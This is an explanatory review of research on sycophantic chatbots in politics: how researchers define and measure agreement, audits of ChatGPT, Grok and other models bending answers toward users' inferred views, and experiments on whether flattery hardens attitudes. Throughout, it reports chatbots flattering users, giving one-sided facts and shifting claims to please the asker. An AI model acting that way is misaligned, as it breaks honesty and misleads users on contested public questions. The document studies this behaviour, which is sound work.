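# How Agreeable Chatbots Affect Political Views and the Skills of Democratic Argument

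## What does it mean for a chatbot to be too agreeable about politics?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini tend to go along with their users. They praise questions, affirm feelings and often agree with opinions the user has just expressed, in part because companies train them on human ratings of their replies. Researchers call this habit sycophancy. In politics, the worry is that an agreeable chatbot might harden people's existing views, and that it might also replace arguments with other people, in which citizens practise defending a position and hearing out someone else's.

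Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the government should require a licence for every gun, and asks what it thinks. One chatbot replies that this is a thoughtful position and that the feeling behind it makes sense, but offers no facts. A second skips the compliments and lists several accurate findings that favour licensing, but leaves out every finding against it. A third thanks the user for raising the subject, then gives the best case against licensing: it lets officials delay or refuse a constitutional right, and it burdens people who obey the law while those who buy guns illegally ignore it.

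All three replies are polite, including the one that argues back. Only the first contains validation, which means telling users that their view or feeling is right or reasonable, with or without facts. A chatbot agrees when it adopts the user's position as its own ("yes, licences should be compulsory"), and none of the three did that. The second reply is the hardest to recognise as too agreeable, because each sentence in it would pass a fact-check. Blum (2026), in *AI, Elections and the Making of an Informed Electorate*, warns teachers that facts give an incomplete picture if they support only one position. Praise and selected facts also seem to affect users differently. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that one-sided facts drove the effect of chatbots on attitudes, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the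 conversation.

Agreeableness, then, is the general tendency to go along with, support and praise the user, and much of it is harmless manners. Sycophancy is agreeableness that comes at the cost of accuracy, balance or the user's own interests. Definitions in the literature vary. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, speak of excessive agreement, flattery or validation, which leaves open how much is excessive. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a stricter rule with three conditions, all of them necessary:

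1. The user gives a cue, such as a stated belief or a leading question.
2. The reply shifts toward that cue.
3. The shift damages the reply as a source of knowledge, for example by dropping a needed correction or a relevant alternative.

Warmth, empathy and honest agreement do not count as sycophancy by themselves. The rule is new, and its first trial covered 48 items, but it sorts the gun replies fairly well. The third reply never shifts toward the user. The first is borderline because Li and colleagues count praise as sycophantic when it could mislead, and a user who asked for an opinion and got a compliment may well take it as an endorsement. The second reply clearly meets the last condition, since it omits half the evidence, but we can't tell from the reply alone whether it meets the middle one. The chatbot may give everyone the same list, which would be political slant rather than sycophancy.

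### The missing answer key

Sycophancy is simpler to define on factual questions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a reply as sycophantic agreement when the model repeats a user's false claim, and as genuine agreement when the claim is true. It includes only questions the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that errors from lack of knowledge aren't counted as sycophancy. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, describes a study of mathematics and medical advice that similarly distinguished giving way to a user who is wrong ("regressive") from giving way to a user who is right ("progressive").

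The question of whether gun licences should be compulsory fits neither category. Researchers can check claims about how licensing laws affect gun deaths, but there is no correct answer to how much liberty a given number of lives is worth. A chatbot therefore makes no error by siding with the user on that trade-off. Even if it declines to take sides, it may still slant the evidence.

One way around the problem is to measure chatbots against human behavior or human ratings. Cheng and colleagues compared how often 11 models affirmed users' actions with how often humans did. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 participants across three studies read conversations and rate the chatbot. The resulting scale has eight items in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. The conversations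 dealt with stress, moral questions and personal matters, so it isn't clear that the scale applies to party politics. Users' own ratings may also be unreliable, since participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

### Changing only the user

The usual test doesn't require knowing the right answer. Researchers keep the question and the facts the same, change only the view that the user states or implies, and see whether the reply changes. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the everyday example of asking a chatbot whether movies are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. The chatbot is likely to affirm either hunch. To test a chatbot on gun licences, one would ask the same question once as a supporter and once as an opponent. The chatbot is following the user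 if it gives the supporter findings that favour licences and the opponent findings that count against them. If it gives both users the favourable findings, it has a slant of its own.

The simplest form of the test is multiple choice, which is easy to score but rather unlike a conversation. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used 300 political items derived from a quiz by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. In each item, the model sees a user profile that expresses an opinion and must choose from a set of answers. It counts as sycophantic when it picks the answer that matches the profile.

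In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use. They prepared 450 short news events, each with evidence for both the left and the right, and asked 13 models to comment on them. The models saw either the event alone or the event with a political label for the user, a first-person opinion, or both. Three language models, two of them also among the 13 under test, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers measured sycophancy as the distance from the event-only score. The judges also flagged how a comment went wrong. One flag, for omitting one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's, fits the second gun reply exactly. The judging is the study's weak point. The three judges ranked comments on the bare events almost identically (correlations of at least 0.91) but agreed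 less on the shifts caused by a label and an opinion together (0.38 to 0.76).

Real users seldom state their politics, so several studies give the chatbot only hints of the user's views. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested three kinds of hint: contested terms, loaded premises and biographical details. *AI Pandering* (2026) had language models play users with political personas who never named their ideology, in multi-turn conversations. A chatbot can also explain an issue from the user's perspective without ever saying it agrees, which *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) calls perspective sycophancy. Participants in that study rated how closely a model's explanations of ten political topics matched their own views, both when the model had access to their earlier conversations and when it did not.

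The test needs a neutral baseline, which is hard to arrange. *Poli-Bias* (2026) includes a neutral persona as a control, to separate a reaction to the user's nationality from a reaction to being told anything about the user. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model endorsed the user's stance 93% of the time when the prompt cast the model as a casual friend, 5% of the time under a neutral prompt, and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. A sycophancy rate therefore means little without the prompt that produced it. Even a prompt that doesn't mention the user may suggest who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models accommodate whoever they infer is asking, and its researchers also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

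The other difficulty is that a changed reply isn't necessarily worse. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that the line between sycophancy and personalization is unclear. A chatbot that uses hunting rifles as its example when explaining a licensing bill to a hunter has adapted to the user without giving them a worse answer. The test detects adaptation, but someone still has to judge whether the reply became less accurate or balanced.

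### Effects on views and effects on skills

All of this concerns the chatbot's behaviour. The effects of that behaviour on people's political views and on their skills of argument are separate questions.

To study effects on political views, researchers mostly measure three things. Attitude extremity is how far a person's position lies from the midpoint of a scale, so someone at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 has an extremity of 20. Attitude certainty is how sure the person is, and it can change separately from extremity, since people can be quite certain of a moderate position. Affective polarization is the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. The gap can shrink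 because people warm to the other party or because they cool toward their own, so it is worth looking at the two ratings separately.

An extremity score doesn't show whether someone has changed sides, since a person who moves from 70 to 30 is 20 points from the midpoint both times. Some studies therefore measure convergence and divergence instead, meaning whether people who start out leaning in opposite directions end up closer together or further apart.

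To show that a chatbot caused a change, researchers run experiments. In the gun-control study by Rathje and colleagues, as Iyer describes it, participants first stated how far they supported gun control and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot instructed to validate their beliefs, one instructed to challenge them, or a default chatbot with no added instruction to agree or disagree. Random assignment matters because people who would choose a flattering chatbot may already differ from everyone else. The study also had a control condition, which shows how much answers change anyway when people answer the same questions twice. Other experiments use an AI opponent, a chatbot instructed to argue a view the user rejects or to speak as a typical member of the other party. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) instructed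 GPT-4.1 to hold the values typical of a political group and, in one version, to affirm whatever stance the participant took.

Two more terms come up often. Preregistration means that researchers file their predictions and planned analyses before they collect data, so readers can tell a confirmed prediction from a pattern noticed afterwards. Cheng and colleagues preregistered all three of their experiments. Effect size, written *d*, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If the averages differ by 5 points and the standard deviation is 25, *d* is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

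Measuring skills requires different evidence. Deliberation means exchanging reasons with others, as equals, about what a group or society should do. People can learn the skills it requires, including giving reasons, listening, stating an opponent's case fairly, staying civil and finding terms both sides accept. Thermometer ratings don't measure these skills. A proper test gives people a task, such as writing the best case for the side they reject or discussing the issue with a stranger, and has raters score the result without knowing who talked to which chatbot. People must do the task without the chatbot, or the score will partly reflect its work. Asking people whether they feel more skilled is easier but provides much weaker evidence, since someone who has just had a flattering conversation may well say yes.

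A chatbot can affect someone's political views without affecting their skill at arguing, or the reverse. A persuasive chatbot could talk someone into a more moderate view of gun licences without giving them any practice in arguing, while one that challenges them well could improve their arguments without changing their view.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey from February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Political use is much rarer, though it is growing. In August 2026, 15% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). In October, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the upcoming midterm elections (Van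 Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

Other polls give higher numbers, mostly because their questions are broader. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 US adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves 44% who do. That 44% looks high compared with Pew's figure for chatbot use of any kind. The wording may have raised it, since the question began "When using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" and offered a list of reasons to tick. The most common reason was fact-checking (24%), and about 8% said they gathered material to win an argument.

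All these questions measure how many people look for information. Someone who tells a chatbot their opinion of a court ruling and gets a sympathetic answer may not think of that as getting news, so the surveys probably miss some of the conversations in which sycophancy matters most.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year across the countries it covers. Use was higher among people who describe themselves as very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%), which the institute attributes to their greater interest in news.

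## How often do chatbots side with a user's political views?

*AI Pandering*, a March 2026 paper by James Bisbee, Joshua Clinton, Jennifer Larson and Diana Da In Lee of Vanderbilt University, reports that ChatGPT and Grok moved toward endorsing the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of political conversations. However, the "users" were language models instructed to win the argument, and they also determined when they had won.

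### An audit with 15 simulated users

The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese language model, play five people: a populist right-wing activist, a mainstream conservative, a centrist, a mainstream liberal and an anti-establishment progressive. Each persona came in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic version, making 15 simulated users. They discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbot in a series of short messages, and the researchers repeated each combination 100 times. The main audit covered ChatGPT running GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a parallel audit covered Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

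Agreement was measured by the codeword that the simulated user gave to end the chat. The user had to give one codeword once it had convinced the chatbot, and another if it concluded that the chatbot would never agree. The share of conversations that ended in agreement ranged from 50% to 98%, depending on persona and tone.

A second measure doesn't rely on the simulated user's verdict. The researchers converted every message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then computed how close each reply was to the message it answered. For comparison, they paired replies with messages by the same persona on the same topic but from other conversations. Replies became closer in meaning to the user's messages as the conversation went on, mostly with the extreme conservative persona, which had started furthest away. The average gain was tiny, about 0.016 over ten turns, compared with typical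 values between 0.65 and 0.80. Closeness in meaning is also a weak sign of agreement, since a point-by-point rebuttal covers the same content as the message it rebuts.

The third measure concerns facts. After the debates, in the same session, the researchers asked the chatbot how confident "we" can be, from 0 to 100, that global warming is man-made, that the 2020 US elections were secure and that vaccines don't cause autism. The questions were always worded the same way, but the chatbot's stated confidence varied with the persona that had been talking. These were differences of degree, with Grok's averages staying roughly between 80 and 100 for election security and above 96 for vaccines.

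Open questions produced similar results. Asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in 2020, ChatGPT gave a flat "no" in about 60–70% of replies to the extreme conservative persona and more than 85% of replies to centrists and liberals. The other replies to conservatives tended to acknowledge "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no almost every time, whichever persona was asking. So the chatbots softened their answers only when a question left room for hedging.

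Recommendations varied much more. Both chatbots matched news outlets to the persona, but ChatGPT recommended liberal and centrist outlets to a wider range of personas than Grok did, while Grok recommended conservative outlets, particularly Fox News, more widely. Grok recommended conservative authors to the extreme conservative persona more than 90% of the time and to the progressive one less than 4% of the time. Restaurant recommendations also followed stereotypes, with ChatGPT suggesting health food to the progressive persona about three times as often as to any other. However, chatbots may draw on different outlets from the ones they recommend. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced the web pages that five models used to answer voters' questions about the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok relied heavily on the New York Times.

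Across the measures, the effect was strongest for extreme and confrontational personas. The researchers suggest that a user who won't budge makes the chatbot look harder for common ground. They also labelled whether replies encouraged users to act on their views, and found at least implicit encouragement in 66% to 99% of conversations, depending on persona and tone.

### What the 60–90% figure counts

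A model instructed to persuade may record a polite concession as successful persuasion. The researchers checked for a related problem, that the simulated user might drift toward the chatbot's position and then report agreement. GPT-4o read the conversations and judged that, in most conditions, the personas held their position in over 85% of them. This is evidence that the personas were consistent, but it doesn't show whether they judged the chatbot correctly.

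A well-informed person could accept several of the personas' positions without flattering anyone. The centrist persona believed that vaccines are broadly safe and that US elections are generally secure, so a chatbot that agreed was right. One of the populist persona's beliefs was that people have a right to question official medical claims, while the mainstream liberal persona believed that medical professionals and regulators should determine vaccine safety. A person can hold both views. Other pairs do conflict. The conservative persona called voter ID a reasonable safeguard, while the liberal one said that many election integrity laws suppress votes. A chatbot that endorses both of those positions is inconsistent, but the headline figure counts all these cases together.

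The researchers consider their estimates an upper bound. Their personas state a political outlook more clearly and consistently than most real users would, which makes it easier for a chatbot to infer what the user wants to hear.

The researchers therefore looked for the same pattern in WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 English conversations between real people and older ChatGPT models. Too few users stated their politics (the researchers found 3 self-described conservatives and 39 liberals), so the researchers compared vocabulary instead. They listed 60 pairs of terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored the user's and the chatbot's words separately from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). They left out conversations in which the user asked for a particular perspective.

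Across 7,674 political conversations, a one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in ChatGPT's. Controlling for topic, country and model hardly changed this figure. It rose to 0.42 when the researchers compared conversations by the same person, so ChatGPT's wording followed the user's even when one person switched vocabulary between chats. This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to simulated users, but the scores measure only wording, so a reply that finds no proof of "voter fraud" counts as conservative framing even though it contradicts the user.

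### What changes when the chatbot knows the user

Most WildChat conversations are short, so the chatbot learns little about the person. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Shomik Jain and colleagues at MIT and Penn State studied models that had much more information about the user. Thirty-eight US college students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking whatever they normally would, and sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and had each model do two tasks.

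The first task, personal advice, used ten situations from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint at wrongdoing. Each model answered with no chat history, with the full two weeks of chats, and with a "memory profile", a summary of the user based on those chats. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no history | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
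|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In three of the five models, a short profile raised sycophancy far more than the long history it was drawn from. One reason may be that the profile came with an instruction to personalize. Length alone also had some effect. When the researchers filled the history with unrelated synthetic conversations, sycophancy rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini. All these models are now at least a generation old, and GPT 5.1, the newest, was the only one unaffected by either kind of user history.

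The second task was political and had a different result. Students rated how close explanations by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini were to their own views on a four-point scale. Access to the chat history made no significant difference by itself. It mattered only when the model could infer the student's politics from the chats. To test this, the researchers had the model guess the student's politics and asked the student to rate the guess. When students rated the guess very accurate, the explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to their views than when the model declined to guess.

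GPT 4.1 Mini guessed the political views of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude did so for 45%, although few of the students had used the chatbot mainly for politics. Memory could make the effect larger, but the political task didn't include memory profiles. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the study covered only 38 students and two models.

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) ran a very small test of ChatGPT's own memory on political questions. They gave one account typical Republican statements about guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, and gave another the Democratic counterparts. They did this once through memory and once through custom instructions, a settings box in which users describe themselves. Then they asked eight questions about other topics and compared the replies with those from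 an account that held no information about the user.

The answers followed each persona's inferred politics even though no statement had named a party. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT's suggestions to the Republican persona with custom instructions included securing the border and setting term limits for Congress. Its suggestions to the Democratic counterpart included automatic voter registration and clean energy. When asked how to improve the world, it suggested church programmes and border enforcement to the Republican persona. The replies about the effects of climate change were much alike, and all the replies about voter registration agreed that it is necessary.

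The study doesn't show how much of this is chance, because ChatGPT answered most questions only once per persona. The two versions of the Republican persona also shared no more vocabulary with each other (an overlap of 0.23) than with the Democratic ones (0.24 to 0.25). In one incidental but telling observation, however, ChatGPT stored the Democratic persona's support for diversity programmes after a single message. The Republican persona argued against such programmes through 20 messages and met strong counterarguments throughout, and ChatGPT saved its view only after a direct order to remember it.

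### Chatbots with a lean of their own

ChatGPT's answers to the account that had told it nothing were worded most like its answers to the Democratic persona. Larger studies find the same lean. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel gave three standard questionnaires to six leading models, and all six scored left of centre on all three. On the 500 survey questions that divide Americans most by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time.

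Whether chatbots favour a party depends on the country and the task. A model can write balanced texts and still favour a party when asked whom to vote for. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) covers about 148,000 texts, from analyses to social media posts, that six models wrote on 107 issues before the Swedish election. The texts favoured no party and were mostly near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, with clear deviations on migration, crime and gender. In Denmark, chatbots tended to favour certain parties when researchers asked them whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026).

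A developer can also change a chatbot's political lean. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok's answers had moved to the right (Fortune, 2025). One expert traced the shift to new internal instructions that told Grok to assume some media information is biased.

Chatbots might pull people toward the centre if their own positions are fairly moderate. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued this in March 2026, using what Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, calls a simulation. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* reports that it drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, every major chatbot nudges users toward more moderate views, Grok toward the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek toward the centre-left. The latter three would move most people slightly to the left.

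UnHerd, a British opinion site, called the analysis methodologically questionable at best. The main limit is that the analysis used a simulation, which can show where chatbots stand relative to the public. Researchers would need real conversations to show that people move toward the chatbots' positions.

Two studies of actual use give little support to the idea that chatbots bring the political views of left and right closer together. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations between people and language models with deliberative polls, events at which ordinary citizens discuss policy in depth. The polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, but the chatbot conversations showed no evidence of doing so, although 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. That comparison wasn't preregistered. *Large Language Models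 Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examined comments on an online platform before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberal users' comments moved further left and conservative users' comments further right, while hostility toward the other side declined. Some of the change may come from models altering what people wrote rather than from changes in people's views, since comments written with a model's help shifted toward the stance of whatever they were replying to.

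### How a model can lean and bend

It may seem that a model either has political views or adopts the user's. A little arithmetic shows how it can do both. Let *b* be the position of its answer when it knows nothing about the user, *u* the position it attributes to the user, and *k* the fraction of the distance between them that it travels. The answer then lies at

*b* + *k*(*u* − *b*).

With *k* = 0 the model gives everyone the same answer, and with *k* = 1 its answer matches the user's own position. Suppose the scale runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the model leans slightly left at −2, and *k* is one half. A conservative at +6 gets an answer at +2, and a progressive at −6 gets one at −4. With the same *k*, the model moves four points for the conservative and only two for the progressive, because it started closer to the progressive.

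Törnberg and Schimmel measured such an asymmetry. When they added one sentence saying the asker was a conservative Republican, the share of the 500 questions on which the models sided with Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%. By their main measure, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. The models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right. This fits with their having more room to move in that direction, and would be odd if their answers reflected firm political views, but six models are too few to conclude much from the correlation.

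Part of the measured lean may come from models bending toward the user they assume they have. When asked which answer an anonymous asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75% of the time, and they usually described the asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. A questionnaire never quite measures *b* in the formula, because the model always makes some guess about *u*. In the conservative condition, the added sentence was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". This closely resembles the prompts people use to make a model play a role, so some of the large shift in that condition may be role-play.

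The same arithmetic resolves much of the conflict between *AI Pandering* and the Financial Times. The conservative at +6 in the example gets an answer at +2. That is four points more conservative than the answer an unknown user would get, so an audit that compares users will find pandering. It is also four points more moderate than the conservative's own view, so a comparison between chatbots and the public will find a pull toward the centre. Both findings are correct, but a position score can't settle which matters more for the user, since an answer at +2 might contain mild support or strong arguments on both sides. Settling that requires examining what the answers say, for instance by counting the arguments for and against the user's view, as the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann have done.

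The formula is too simple in at least two ways. First, a model doesn't have a single *k*. Among the 13 models that Fu and colleagues tested, those that shifted most in response to a user's stated opinion weren't necessarily those that shifted most in response to a political label. Second, when a user gave both, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. Instructing the model to adopt a political persona mainly changed its starting point and had little effect on how far it then shifted toward the user's views. Removing a chatbot's slant therefore doesn't by itself make it less sycophantic.

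A chatbot's response can depend on the user's political identity as well as on the distance between two positions. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org as conversations with language models. They then ran nearly 150,000 more conversations in which they varied the user's politics, expertise, rhetoric and position. The models were more receptive to left-leaning users, even when left- and right-leaning users defended the same position or took part in the same conversation. Further training on different political texts could largely erase this preference or reverse it.

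## Do agreeable chatbots make political views more extreme?

In the best-known experiments, a short conversation with a chatbot instructed to agree made people's political views slightly more extreme and made people surer of them, although two other studies found no such effect. Most people use default chatbots, and the evidence suggests that a single conversation with one has little or no effect.

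### Flattery compared with a chat about pets

The best-known experiments are the three in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a September 2025 preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues with 3,285 participants in all. In the first, on gun control, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with a default, sycophantic or disagreeable version of GPT-4o. In the control condition, the chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026).

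The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people and a newer model, GPT-5. The researchers assigned each participant one of three other issues: abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

Iyer found that the sycophantic chatbot raised attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points, equivalent to moving from 70 to about 73 on a scale from 0 to 100. Certainty rose more, by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control, making people more moderate.

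The two instructed chatbots therefore left people about five points apart, but nearly half of that gap came from the disagreeable one. A study that compared only those two would make the effect of flattery look almost twice as large as it was. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues avoid this problem in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which is about personal relationships. They mainly compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking a side, and they added a challenging chatbot only in the last two of their five studies.

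The comparison between the default chatbot and the conversations about pets matters most for everyday use. Rathje and colleagues had predicted that default GPT-4o would make views more extreme, but Iyer reports that it had no significant effect on extremity. The effect may still not be zero. Four equal groups would have had about 270 people each, and an experiment of that size could easily miss an effect of about half a point. But the result suggests that default GPT-4o influenced people's views much less than GPT-4o instructed to flatter.

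This is compatible with the pandering that *AI Pandering* found in the same model, since a chatbot that moves only partway toward a user's views needn't make those views more extreme. The sycophantic chatbot in the experiments had instructions to move all the way to the user's views. Users can write similar custom instructions, so the result for sycophantic chatbots could also occur in ordinary use.

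### One-sided facts and praise

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to find out which part of sycophancy caused its effects. They dropped the default chatbot and split each of the two instructed chatbots into a version that gave facts and a version that gave none. For example, one version supported the participant's view with evidence, while another only told them they were right. The 1,183 participants talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini.

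When the chatbots presented facts, the sycophantic one left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable one did, but there was no such difference when they presented no facts. How much people enjoyed a chatbot depended on whether it validated them, not on whether it presented facts.

This result warrants some caution for two reasons. Iyer reports a comparison between sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots, so part of the difference may come from opposing facts that drew people toward the middle. And with 1,183 people spread over at least four conditions, the experiment could have missed a small effect of validation alone. Still, the result makes sense, and we can see why with a little probability.

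Suppose six equally good studies test whether gun licences reduce deaths. Three find that they do and three find that they don't, and each finding is twice as likely if it is true as if it is false. A supporter who is 60% sure that licences work starts with odds of 1.5 to 1. Each favourable study doubles those odds and each unfavourable one halves them, so the supporter is 60% sure again after reading all six.

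If the chatbot presents only the three favourable studies, the supporter's odds rise to 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. An opponent who starts at 40% and sees only the three unfavourable studies falls to 8%. The gap between them grows from 20 points to 84, although every study they read was real. A compliment has no such effect on a careful reasoner, because a flattering chatbot would give it whether or not licences work.

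Real people move far less than this, partly because their views on guns rest on values as well as evidence. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann examine whether flattering advice actually drives people with opposing views apart.

Both people in the example mistakenly treat three selected studies as a fair sample. Anyone who knew about the selection would discount them. But participants saw bias in the disagreeable chatbots and not in the sycophantic ones, so they were inclined to discount the evidence that might have corrected them and accept the evidence that couldn't.

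Rathje and colleagues also found that, across the three experiments, people consistently preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them. The sycophantic chatbots also made people more likely to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is a second kind of overconfidence, alongside the rise in certainty, though it isn't a political attitude.

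Tone is therefore a poor guide to spotting the problem. A chatbot that calls the question brilliant and then gives the best evidence on both sides probably does less harm than a dry one that lists only studies that support the user's view. A better check, which researchers use, is to ask again as someone with the opposite view, in a new conversation with memory switched off. If the third experiment's result holds, a company that only removed the compliments would make its chatbot less enjoyable but do little to keep users' views from becoming more extreme.

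### An issue few people know well

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, a subject less familiar to most Americans than guns or abortion. Under this system, voters rank the candidates, and if nobody wins a majority, the last-placed candidate is eliminated and those ballots go to the voters' next choices.

The experiment separately varied the slant and tone of the information an AI search tool gave participants. The information either favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, and the tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant had a strong effect on attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect of its own.

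The two effects rank in the same order as in the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, even though the issue and design were different. The effect of tone is harder to reconcile with that experiment, in which sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots that gave no facts had the same effect on extremity. The difference may arise because people who know little about a policy rely more on cues such as a friendly manner. Consistent with this, people who had already come across ranked-choice voting were less affected by both the slant and the tone.

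Participants who tended to assume that machines are more objective or accurate than humans, a rule of thumb psychologists call the machine heuristic, were more easily swayed by slanted information. Surprisingly, those who already trusted AI were less easily swayed.

The experiment is less informative about extremity because the tool's slant was assigned at random, regardless of the participant's opinion. The result shows how well slanted information persuades people, whereas a sycophantic chatbot adopts the slant the user already has.

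### Two studies that found no hardening

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* is the most direct challenge to Rathje and colleagues. In this preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, GPT-4 was instructed to either strengthen or weaken participants' stated views on issues including housing, immigration and economic policy, while a control group had a non-political conversation. The conversations meant to weaken views made people less confident in their beliefs, but those meant to strengthen them had no detectable effect.

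This result conflicts with the four-point rise in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found, and the studies' sample sizes are too similar to explain the difference. The instructions may matter, since a model told to "strengthen this person's view" could argue a case the person already knows, while one told to "validate this person's view" agrees with them. The studies also used different issues and models. People who start out nearly certain have little room to become more certain, which could hide an increase in either study. There is little direct evidence for any of these explanations. The safest reading is that agreement can harden views under some conditions, but that the effect is small enough to disappear when the conditions change.

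The second null result comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had British participants research climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. In one trial, 1,711 people used either default GPT-4o, a version instructed to support their existing beliefs, or a version instructed to argue for a randomly chosen side. The instructed versions changed beliefs no more than the default one.

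This result is weaker evidence against hardening than it appears. The main outcome was how much people agreed with true and false statements about each topic. A sycophantic chatbot should make believers in a statement agree with it more and doubters agree with it less, and those changes would largely cancel out in the average. The reported estimate also combines both instructed versions of the chatbot, and the persuasive version argued against the user's view half the time. The study's "extremism" measure counted people who crossed the midpoint of the scale, so it would not detect a move from mild to total agreement.

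The same study provides more useful evidence about default chatbots. In another trial, 584 people researched the topics using GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral with default settings, and 563 used an internet search engine. Research moved people's political views slightly in a progressive direction, by nearly the same amount in both groups. Looking up a political question with a default chatbot therefore seems to affect people's views about as much as searching for it online. However, the participants were completing a research task, and the result may not hold for someone who invites agreement by complaining to a chatbot about a court ruling.

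### Do the effects last or add up?

Rathje and colleagues measured the effect of one brief conversation. A shift of 2.68 points hardly matters if it fades by the next morning, but even a shift that small could become serious if each conversation adds to the one before.

In theory, a chatbot's agreement should have some cumulative effect. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model, built at MIT, of a user who updates beliefs perfectly rationally. The user proposes a hunch and the chatbot affirms it. The user then becomes more confident and proposes a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms. As this repeats, even a perfectly rational user can spiral into a false belief.

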